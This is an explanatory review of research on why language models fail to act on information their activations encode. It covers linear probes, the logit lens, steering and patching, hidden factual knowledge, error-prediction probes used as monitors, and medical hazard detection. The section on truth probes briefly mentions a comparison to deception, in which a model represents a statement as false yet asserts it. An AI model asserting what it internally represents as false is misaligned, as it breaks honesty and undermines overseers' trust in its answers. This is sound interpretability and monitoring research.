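# Why language models fail to act on information their activations already encode

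## What does it mean to encode something and not act on it?

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. It answered YES every time, although half of the conclusions did not follow. A simple classifier they trained on the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) told valid conclusions from invalid ones with a score of 0.964, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

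This is an example of an encoding-output gap, in which a classifier recovers information from inside a language model, but the model's output does not reflect that information or contradicts it. Researchers have reported such gaps for facts, for the truth of statements and for hazards in a request. They also call the gap hidden knowledge, a knowledge-prediction gap or a knowledge-action gap. Most of the reports date from 2025 and 2026. Most cover open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the method requires access to a model's internal state. These models have 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The number of reports makes their findings look clearer than they are, partly because "the model knows" can mean several things.

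### From text to answer

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). A model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The largest version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers and 48 layers, according to the blogger nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020). The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation, or hidden state.

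In each layer, the attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text, never from later ones, and a small neural network then processes the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the existing vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token's vector plus everything the layers so far have added. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. A fact can therefore be easier to find in the middle of the network than at the end.

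The last layer is followed by the output head, or unembedding, which is a matrix with one row for each vocabulary token. The model multiplies the final hidden state by this matrix to give each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the model outputs the token with the highest logit, appends it to the text and runs again to get the next one.

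For a yes-or-no question, only the difference between two logits counts. This is the logit margin:

*m* = *u* · *h*

Here *h* is the final hidden state and *u*, the readout direction, is the output head's row for YES minus its row for NO. If those two words are the only options, the model answers YES when *m* is above zero and NO when it is below. (A model that generates freely may emit neither word.) The answer therefore depends on a single weighted sum of the thousand or more entries in *h*, and information in *h* that doesn't change this sum has no effect on the answer.

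### Reading activations

To train a linear probe, researchers run the model on inputs with known labels, such as valid and invalid conclusions, and save the activation *h* at one layer and one token position. Then, without changing the model, they fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w* · *h* + *b* is high for one label and low for the other. The probe has about as many weights as the activation has entries, enough to memorise a small training set, so its score is only meaningful on examples it has not seen. How those examples differ from the training set also matters. The logic questions for Qwen3-0.6B came from 30 argument patterns, and Villuri and colleagues trained each probe on 29 of them and tested it on the remaining one, so that recognising a familiar pattern would not help.

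The usual score is the AUROC, or AUC, which is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Say two valid conclusions score 0.9 and 0.4, and two invalid ones 0.6 and 0.1. Three of the four valid-invalid pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Adding 5 to every score would leave it at 0.75, because the AUROC depends only on how the cases are ranked. A model's answer also depends on the threshold between yes and no. A probe's AUROC and a model's accuracy therefore measure different things, and some disputes over hidden knowledge arise from comparing them.

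The logit lens needs no training. *interpreting GPT* introduced it by applying GPT-2's output head to the activations of middle layers, to get the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. Early layers often gave nonsense or shallow guesses, and later layers gradually settled on the final prediction. According to the same post, the lens captures only some of the information present. If every layer first rotated the vector in some arbitrary way, no information would be lost, but the output head would produce gibberish from the middle layers because it expects its input in a different orientation.

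### Changing activations

Probes and the logit lens only read activations. To find out whether the output depends on an activation, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes.

Steering adds a chosen vector *v* to a model's activations *h* while the model runs. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives the general form, *h*′ = *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. A common choice for *v* is the average activation over one group of examples minus the average over another. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) builds its vector this way, scales it to length one and adds it at layer 40 at every token position. Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so any difference in the text from the control run, where α = 0, comes from the added vector.

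Ablation removes an activation's original value. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists the main variants, which replace that value with zeros, the activation's average, random values or the activation's value on another input.

The last of these is close to activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe as overwriting activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model without patching completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". They run it on a matching prompt about the Eiffel Tower, save the layer-20 activation at the word "Tower", and put it into the Colosseum run at the same layer. The model then predicts "Paris", so that activation was enough, in that context, to carry the location. The logit lens gives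 a slightly different result at the same spot, ranking "France" first and "Paris" third. A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret, since the information may be at another layer or position.

### Four things "the model knows" can mean

Take X to be the fact that a conclusion is invalid. Someone who reports that the model knows X may be making any of four claims:

- X is present in the input, in the sense that a reader with enough time could work it out from the prompt.
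- X is decodable: a probe of a stated kind can predict it from the activations.
- X affects the output, so that changing the part of the activation that carries X changes what the model produces, in the expected way.
- X is stated in the model's answer.

None of these guarantees the next. The premises determine whether a conclusion follows even if the model computes nothing from them. A model can also be correct without its answer depending on the facts. For example, a model that answers YES to everything is right about every valid conclusion.

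Researchers most often skip the step of showing that decodable information affects the output. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, treat decodability and effect on the output as logically distinct. Decodability concerns how an input becomes an activation, and a probe can test it. Testing whether the information affects the output, which concerns how an activation becomes an output, takes an intervention. They also argue that a claim of either kind is well defined only once it names the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. One of their examples is a small GPT model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%, so the board had been decodable all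 along, but not in the terms researchers tried first.

Some philosophers require more than decodability before they call an internal state a representation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, adopt three conditions: the state carries information about a property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the state could misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation condition and objects that tying representation to particular tasks loses generality. Information that a probe can find but the model never uses is not a representation on Geiger and colleagues' account. "Encode" is a weaker term, meaning that the information can be decoded, whether or not anything downstream depends on it.

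### Why "decodable" needs a limit on the probe

A model computes its activations from its input, so they cannot contain more information about a label than the input does. This is the data processing inequality from information theory. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied it to BERT, an earlier language model. They concluded that if every sentence produces distinct activations, those activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, so there is no need to probe BERT to find out how much it contains.

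Their assumption of distinct activations is safe for current designs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token in standard GPT-type models. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same hidden state. Their algorithm reconstructed all 100 test prompts exactly from the hidden states at every position in one layer of GPT-2 Small.

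This makes an unrestricted probe useless as evidence about the model. A powerful enough classifier could recover the premises from the activations and do the logic itself, so its success would reflect its own ability. Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best-performing probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of the information present. They are right about that quantity, but the input determines it, so it can't distinguish a model that has worked out the verdict from one that has only stored the question. They concede that the remaining question is how easily a label can be extracted, and they know of only one possible attempt to define this ease.

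The attempt is by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They begin by fixing a family *V* of permitted predictors, for instance all linear classifiers. The usable information that an activation *X* holds about a label *Y* is then

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The first term is the lowest average prediction error (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label) that any member of the family can reach without seeing *X*. The second is the lowest it can reach with *X*. If a label is valid half the time, a predictor that can't see *X* has an average error of at least 1 bit per item. If the best linear probe always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, its error is about 0.15 bits, so the activation holds about 0.85 bits of linearly usable information. If *V* contains every possible function, the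 definition becomes ordinary mutual information and the awkward conclusion follows again.

Unlike information in the classical sense, usable information can grow through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted message in cipher. In the classical sense, the message completely reveals the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would break the code, but a reader who cannot break it learns almost nothing until the message is decrypted. A language model's layers can likewise make information about a label more usable. In Qwen3-0.6B, linear probes for validity score at most 0.60 through layer 4 and about 0.95 by layer 16 on the same prompts.

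Linear probes make sense because the output head is itself linear and, according to Elhage and colleagues, each layer also begins by taking weighted sums of the residual stream. Geiger and colleagues call linear decodability a decent heuristic for what later parts of a system can easily read, but a linear probe can miss information that is present. Suppose a conclusion is valid exactly when two entries of the activation have the same sign, and all four combinations of signs are equally common. No linear probe can beat chance on it, though the sign of the two entries' product gives the answer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes this general situation, in which the total information about a label is high but the usable information is low. A linear probe can also find a direction that nothing in the model reads.

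### A hidden state with two numbers

A toy model shows that a probe can be perfect while the model's answer is useless. The model's final hidden state is (3, +1) for every valid conclusion and (3, −1) for every invalid one, so a probe that reads the second number is always right.

Suppose the readout direction is (1, 1). The margin is 3 + 1 = 4 for valid conclusions and 3 − 1 = 2 for invalid ones. Both are above zero, so the model answers YES to everything. But every valid conclusion has a higher margin than every invalid one, so the margin's AUROC is 1. Moving the threshold from 0 to 3 makes every answer correct, and this requires access only to the logits, not the activations.

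With a readout direction of (1, 0), both margins are 3. The model again answers YES to everything, and the probe is still perfect. This time the logits contain no information about the verdict, so the AUROC of the margin is 0.5 and no threshold helps. Recovering the verdict would require reading the second number with a probe or turning the readout direction towards it. The two models can't be told apart by their answers and probe results, but they can by the AUROC of the margin.

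Interventions also have different effects in the two cases. With direction (1, 0), patching the second number of an invalid item from −1 to +1 changes neither the margin nor the answer. With direction (1, 1), the same patch raises the margin from 2 to 4, but the answer stays YES. The information then affects the logits but not the output word, so whether an experimenter reports that the model uses it will depend on which of the two they measured.

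Steering can also mislead, because it can correct a model's answers without adding information about which conclusions are valid. Adding the same vector α*v* to every final hidden state shifts every margin by the same amount, α(*u* · *v*), which is equivalent to moving the threshold. With direction *u* = (1, 1), adding (−3, 0) changes the margins to 1 and −1 and makes every answer correct. With *u* = (1, 0), the same vector brings both margins to 0. If the vector is added at an earlier layer, the shifts can differ between inputs because later layers don't treat every shifted state alike.

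Real hidden states are noisier, and a single model can have both a bad threshold and a bad direction. The second number may also be 0 for every item, in which case the model has not computed the verdict and there is no gap to explain.

### Five explanations

When a probe does succeed and the output does not follow it, five explanations are available, and more than one can be true of the same model:

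- The measurement produces the gap. The probe may pick up surface features of the text, or the test of the model's output may be too narrow to register what the model can express.
- The answer reaches the logits and is lost at the decision threshold, as with the readout direction (1, 1).
- The model stores the answer in a form that the output layer does not read, as with (1, 0), so that a better-aligned readout would recover it.
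- The information is decodable but idle: no later step of the computation depends on it, and removing it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.
- Training has rewarded the model for saying something other than what its activations encode.

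## How much factual knowledge do models hold that their answers do not show?

Research on the gap began with true and false statements. Burns and colleagues (2022) found directions in activation space that separate true statements from false ones without using labels, and Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers on activations to detect false statements. Burns and colleagues also found that probes answered questions slightly more accurately than the models did. Some researchers compared this mismatch to deception, as if the model represented a statement as false and asserted it anyway.

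*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with those of linear probes trained on their activations, using three datasets. The probes were more accurate for both models on every dataset. For GPT-J, the lead was 0.7 percentage points on general yes-or-no questions, 4.5 points on science exam questions and 20.6 points on factual claims, where the model's own accuracy of 50.4% was no better than guessing. Only the factual claims produced many cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, and the probe also made many errors on those claims. On the other two datasets, most disagreements were on questions where the probe or the model was unsure.

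The probe and the model's output also did better on different inputs. On the yes-or-no and science questions, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. A weighted average of their probabilities beat the probe alone in four of the six combinations of model and dataset, and it raised GPT-J's accuracy on the science questions from 88.6% to 90.5%. A probe can therefore miss some of what a model knows, including answers that the output gets right. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt template in each experiment and thought better prompts would probably change the pattern, especially for the factual claims.

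### Knowledge as ranking

One answer is a poor test of what a model knows, because it can change with the wording of the question or the decoding method. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, instead define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above plausible wrong ones. For each question they form every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, score all the answers with some function, and compute

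K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

A tie counts as a failure. The full definition also averages over paraphrases of the question, but the experiment used only one wording per question. K resembles the AUROC, except that it compares only answers to the same question. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

K depends on both the model and the scoring function. External functions use only the model's token probabilities, while internal functions can also use its hidden states. A model counts as having hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function reaches a higher average K than every external function, by a margin too large to be chance.

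One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same code. For Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, the table gives the scores of six candidate answers. The answer probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For P(True), Gekhman and colleagues show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and take the probability it assigns to the option "correct".

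| Candidate | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Answer probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW" but ranks "Volvo Buses" above none, so it scores 3/8. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers, tied with "BMW Group", and ranks "Volvo" above two, so it scores 5/8. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so it scores 8/8.

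But a K of 1 means only that the probe ranked the six answers in the right order. Its highest score is 0.465, so with the usual threshold of 0.5 it would classify all six as wrong, including the right ones. It also scores "Volvo" only just above "BMW Group".

### Three models and 1,700 questions

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, each on about 1,700 questions covering four relations: who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. They chose these relations because the correct answers are hard to guess and there is little dispute about them.

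For each question, the researchers collected the model's greedy answer and 1,000 random samples. For 64% of questions, these did not include the dataset's correct answer, so the researchers added it. A fourth model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, labelled every answer as correct or incorrect. The researchers checked 1,080 of its labels by hand and estimated that 91 to 100% of the answers it labelled correct were in fact correct, depending on the relation.

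The three external scores were answer probability, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and P(True). The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it had processed the question and a candidate answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, each paired with that correct answer and one wrong answer sampled at a high temperature. They chose questions the model had answered correctly so that the probe would learn to tell apart answers to the same question, and not just recognise questions that the model tends to get wrong.

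The probe had a higher average K than all three external scores for every model and every relation. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score (for example, 0.70 rather than 0.50). The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that training data, training methods or architecture may explain this gap between models, but they did not test this.

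P(True) was the best external score in every case, and Llama's gap would have been much larger without it. These models can often verify an answer that they are unlikely to produce, so some knowledge that looks hidden when a model answers a question can be found by asking it whether a proposed answer is correct.

The gain in accuracy was smaller than the gap in K. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7% on average, a relative improvement of 12%. Choosing by answer probability reached 22.3%. Models with larger gaps also didn't consistently gain more. Gemma had the largest gap and improved by 1.0 point, while Llama had the smallest and improved by 3.3 points. K averages over all pairs, whereas accuracy depends only on which answer ranks first, so a probe can rank many wrong answers lower without changing which answer is chosen. Gekhman and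 colleagues don't report the accuracy from choosing by P(True), their strongest external score.

### Correct answers that never appear

In *Inside-Out*, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong for 56% of the questions. For some of these, amounting to 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate once the researchers added it to the list. The figure is 7.2% if the correct answer must also have a probability below 1%. If the correct answers had been among the samples, choosing by probe score would have given an accuracy of 32.0%, but no one could reach that in practice without already having the answers.

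In these cases, the model recognized the correct answer but didn't produce it. It might have done so after some reasoning, but the prompt told it to reply with the entity and nothing else. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) later tested the effect of writing out reasoning first in three larger models, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B. It used two sets of questions, one of which covered the same four relations. With reasoning, all three models were more likely to produce at least one correct answer in up to 100 attempts. For Qwen3-32B on the other set, SimpleQA-Verified, the share of questions with at least one correct answer nearly doubled at some numbers of attempts.

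Reasoning helped even though few of these questions involve more than one step. Part of the benefit came from the extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a single attempt was 55.4% on the four relations, against 45.7% without reasoning. A single copy of the sentence helped less. Related facts also helped. A short list of facts from the reasoning, excluding statements that gave away the answer, recovered most of the benefit even with reasoning switched off. The 1,000 failed attempts in *Inside-Out* may therefore reflect the short-answer format as much as a limit on what the models can recall, although no one has run this test on the same three models.

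In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpressed facts without using probes, so they could include closed models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model, given the original passage up to the missing name or date, can supply it either by completing the text or by answering a question about it. They count the fact as known if the model correctly answers four questions without the passage, two of which run in the reverse direction (for instance, from a band's first venue to the band). A model passes each task if most of its responses are correct. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% of them without reasoning.

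Part of this difference comes from the definitions. A model needs to pass only one of two tasks to count as encoding a fact, but four out of four to count as knowing it. If it had an independent 90% chance of passing each task, it would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%, even though the tasks were equally difficult. Real tasks are not independent, and Calderon and colleagues have other evidence that recall is the problem. Models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but when given several options they recognised the answer equally well in both directions. Reasoning also recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models encoded but did not know directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may often elicit knowledge that seems accessible only from a model's internals.

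### The probe had training and the external scores did not

By definition, a model has hidden knowledge only if an internal score beats every external one. *Inside-Out* tests three external scores, none with fitted parameters, while its internal score comes from a probe trained on 2,000 labelled pairs of answers on the same four relations. The 40% gap therefore combines the difference in access to hidden states with the difference in training for the task.

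Gekhman and colleagues accept trained scoring functions if the training data contain none of the tested facts. They removed overlapping questions, so the probe could not have memorised the answers. They also point out that a single internal function is enough to show that hidden knowledge exists, but the comparison still depends on how high the best external function would score. They did not test a trained external function, and they describe their study as an approximation of the definition.

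A matched test would fit an external score on the same 2,000 pairs, such as a weighted sum of answer probability, length-adjusted probability and P(True). K, like the AUROC, depends only on the order of the answers, which a weighted sum could change but moving a threshold or rescaling a single score would not. The gap would probably shrink, though a better internal score could widen it again.

The phrase "every external function" is also too broad if taken literally. A model has many more logits than its final hidden state has entries, so the full set of logits normally determines that state. An external function with access to all of them could reproduce the output of any probe on that state. As with unrestricted probes, the comparison is informative only if the internal and external functions both come from limited families.

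Liu and colleagues came close to a matched test by fine-tuning GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs and comparing its answers with those of a probe on the original model. The fine-tuned model was more accurate by 6.9% on the science questions and 4.0% on the factual claims, while the probe was more accurate by 1.7% on the yes-or-no questions. So training can make a model's answers more accurate than a probe's. However, fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights, which gives it far more freedom than a linear probe, and some of the improvement could come from new abilities rather than better expression of old ones.

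An external score that takes less compute did well in *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), which predicts how sensitive a language model is to shortcuts in physics problems. A probe on hidden states beat a classifier based on the words of the problem by 0.11 in AUROC. But the probe scored only 0.033 higher than a fitted score based on the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. With 135 families of problems, the 95% interval for that difference ran from −0.074 to +0.141, so the experiment does not show which of the two predicts better. The paper recommends a fitted external score as the default comparison for probes. The task is very different from recalling a spouse or a record label, but the same recommendation would suit *Inside-Out*.

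Villuri and colleagues go further, arguing that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. In their logic task, the margin between YES and NO ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.980 for the 8-billion-parameter version, where the probe's advantage was only 0.008. They contrast this with the approach of Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), who realign internal representations to improve answers to multiple-choice questions. The logit result doesn't automatically apply to *Inside-Out*, where P(True), a score of the same type as the YES-NO margin, still ranked answers less well than the probe. A bad threshold can't explain that gap, because K doesn't depend on a threshold.

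The probe could also have learned some difference in form between correct and wrong answers, because all the correct answers in its training data matched the dataset's wording exactly and all the wrong ones were sampled at high temperature. The correct answers that the researchers later added to the lists had the dataset's wording too. A classifier given only the text of the question and answer would show how much this matters.

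### Knowing the answer and expecting an error

Many studies that appear to support hidden knowledge test an easier claim, that activations predict whether an answer is wrong. A model can carry information about its own uncertainty without encoding the right answer. Suppose a score is 0.9 for every answer to an easy question and 0.2 for every answer to a hard one. If the model gets the easy question right and the hard one wrong, the score predicts its errors perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But all the candidate answers to a given question tie, so the score never ranks a right answer above a wrong one, and K is 0.

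In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect errors in four models from the Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B families, using ten datasets. They found that the signal was strongest at the tokens containing the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, a probe at those tokens had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for a probe at the last token of the response and 0.75 for the best method based on logits. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the probe's lead over logits was smaller, 0.83 against 0.79.

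At first the probes seemed to transfer between datasets, with most scores above 0.5, but little of this transfer remained once Orgad and colleagues subtracted what the logits alone achieved. The remaining transfer was mostly between tasks that need similar skills, such as datasets that both test factual recall or both test common sense. They conclude that models have several separate signals of correctness and no universal one. This makes it harder to describe the probes as reading a model's belief about what is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is truthful.

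One experiment comes closer to testing whether the model knows the answer. Researchers sampled 30 responses to each question and used the probe to choose one. Accuracy rose on all three tasks, by 30 to 40 points for some kinds of question. The large gains came where the model had no preference for the correct answer, including questions on which it mostly repeated the same wrong one. The model's ordinary answer to such questions is almost always wrong, leaving a lot of room for improvement. On trivia questions that the model already mostly got right, the probe added little.

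Before a model writes anything, its activations can also be used to predict whether it will answer correctly. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) averaged activations at the last token of the question, separately for questions the model went on to answer correctly and incorrectly, and used the difference between the two averages as a probe. They trained the probe on trivia questions and tested it on other subjects. For comparison, they trained a classifier that used only a separate model's embeddings of the question text, not the tested model's activations.

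| Model | Text only, trivia | Probe, trivia | Probe, cities | Probe, simple arithmetic | Probe, maths word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.852 | 0.804 | 0.732 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.759 | 0.826 | 0.880 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.807 | 0.758 | 0.842 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.790 | 0.735 | 0.879 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.846 | 0.796 | 0.880 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
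| Ministral 8B | 0.789 | 0.734 | 0.840 | 0.844 | 0.578 |

On trivia, the text-only classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. Much of what the probe detects there could be the question's difficulty, which a classifier can estimate from the text alone. The probe did better on new subjects. On questions about which country a city is in, the text-only classifier scored between 0.66 and 0.71, well below the probe. This suggests that the activations contain information about the model's own abilities that carries over from one kind of fact to another.

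The probe predicted success on sums such as 5 plus 2, but did little better than chance on GSM8K, a set of word problems that take several steps. The model's state before it starts a calculation may contain little information about whether the calculation will succeed. The direction the probe learned from trivia may also be the wrong one for mathematics, since probes trained on each dataset did reasonably well on that dataset. On the simple sums, the confidence Llama 3.3 70B stated in words predicted success better than the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.913 against 0.835.

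None of these scores shows that the model has the right answer in its activations, because the probe gives each question one score before there are any candidate answers to compare. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the questions to which a model replied "I don't know" had the lowest scores, and they interpret the direction as a measure of confidence. For those questions, the model's output expressed what the probe detected, so there was no gap between its activations and its answer.

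A model's errors may be predictable without its own activations. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares classifiers trained on a model's own hidden states with classifiers trained on another model's hidden states for the same questions. The two did about equally well on ordinary test sets, because models tend to fail on the same questions. When the test set contained only questions on which the models differed, the model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematical reasoning. A model's hidden states therefore hold some information about its factual recall that another model's do not, but most of an ordinary error probe's accuracy is not evidence of that information.

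### Errors that output confidence misses

Another way to isolate what activations add is to control for the model's confidence. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) measured how well a linear probe's scores correlate with the next-token prediction loss at each token, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. He compared the correlation before and after controlling for the probability of the model's top choice and the length of the activation vector.

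These controls removed an average of 60.3% of the correlation across 14 models, with individual models ranging from 44% to 76%. In the smallest GPT-2, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289. On average, then, more than half of the signal this kind of probe measured was also available from the output. A second control, a small neural network trained on the last layer, removed about half of the remaining correlation in GPT-2.

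How much of the correlation remained after the controls depended heavily on the model. With the first set of controls, it was 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 3B but only 0.091 for Llama 3.2 3B, which is below the 0.15 that Carmichael treats as detectable. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and attention heads and vectors of the same length, but their correlations were 0.313 and 0.093. Size doesn't explain the differences either, because the smaller Llama 3.2 1B had a correlation of 0.286.

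The Pythia models allow a more controlled comparison because they share their training data and most of their training method. The three with 24 layers and 16 attention heads all had correlations of about 0.10, and the other six had correlations between 0.21 and 0.38. In one of the three, the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the correlation was about 0.30 early in training and then fell, even as the model got better at predicting text. Carmichael concludes that architecture determines whether training preserves the signal. The Pythia results fit this, but no other model in the family has either 24 layers or 16 heads, so we can't tell from them which of the two matters. The contrast between Mistral and Llama suggests that the training method matters too.

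These differences have little effect on how many errors a monitor would catch. Carmichael had the probe and a monitor based on output confidence each flag a fixed share of tokens, then counted the errors that only the probe caught. At 10% of tokens, the probe on Qwen 2.5 7B caught an extra 9.8% of errors, and the one on Llama 3.1 8B, with a far weaker correlation, caught an extra 9.7%. Random flags would also catch some errors that confidence misses. On GPT-2, the probe caught an extra 10.8% at the same share, compared with 8.1% for random flags. At 20% of tokens, the probe caught 14.9% and random flags caught 13.0%.

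Carmichael also applied the probes to question answering, where they caught about one in eight errors at the 20% rate. He did not calculate how many errors random flags would have caught on these tasks, so the result may be little better than chance. The probes' signal predicts surprising tokens, but it was close to chance at identifying plausible, fluently written falsehoods from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The AUROCs for three models were 0.499, 0.568 and 0.556.

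## Do models detect hazards and impossible requests that they then ignore?

Unlike naming a book's author, which requires recalling something from training, noticing that a patient's message describes an emergency or that a calculation divides by zero mostly requires reading the prompt. This makes a failure to react look worse. It also makes a probe's success easier to explain, because the wording of the prompt may reveal the label before the model has worked anything out.

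### Four hundred triage cases

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on medical triage, the task of deciding how urgently a patient needs care. They gave the model 400 short cases and asked it to assess whether each contained a clinical hazard and, if so, to recommend an action. Physicians had labelled 144 of the cases as hazards, such as drug interactions, overdoses and obstetric emergencies, and the other 256 as benign. The model replied in free text, and a program searched each reply for phrases such as "call 911", "urgent care" and "call your doctor". The program counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained at least one of these phrases.

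By this count, the model detected 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45.1%, and raised a false alarm on 40 of the 256 benign cases. Linear probes on the model's activations, averaged over all prompt tokens, did far better, separating hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982 at the best layer. Basu and colleagues subtract 45.1% from 98.2% and report a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model's activations encode and what its output shows.

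### Four attempts at correction

If the model's activations contain the hazard, changing them might bring it into the reply. Basu and colleagues tried four methods.

Steerling-8B, a different model, passes its computation through a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts, and an experimenter can overwrite how active each one is. For each case, Basu and colleagues set a chosen activity level for the 20 concepts most closely tied to that case's type of hazard.

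A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent each activation as a sum of features, most of which are inactive at any moment. Basu and colleagues trained one on layer 14 of Qwen, found 3,695 features associated with hazards, and fixed the top 20 at their average level in detected hazards.

The intervention is a form of steering that adds a vector at layer 22, although the paper calls it activation patching. The vector is the average activation for detected hazards minus the average for missed ones, scaled to length one.

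Their last method, steering with a "truthfulness separator vector", uses the same subtraction at layer 23 and adds the result to the last token's activation at strengths of up to 10.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
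| Sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random vector, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The concept layer looks like the wrong place to intervene. Changing random concepts corrected more missed hazards than changing the relevant ones did, and the result for hazard concepts comes from switching them off, which should have made detection worse. These changes mostly just disturbed the model. In Steerling-8B, 99.92% of concept activations are below 0.01, so the layer probably contributes little to the reply.

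The zeros for the autoencoder are harder to interpret. Later layers may have compensated for the change, as Basu and colleagues suggest, but the intervention may also have been too weak or may never have taken effect. Doubling the level of the features didn't change Qwen's replies, and neither did a control with random features. Since no setting changed the replies, we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

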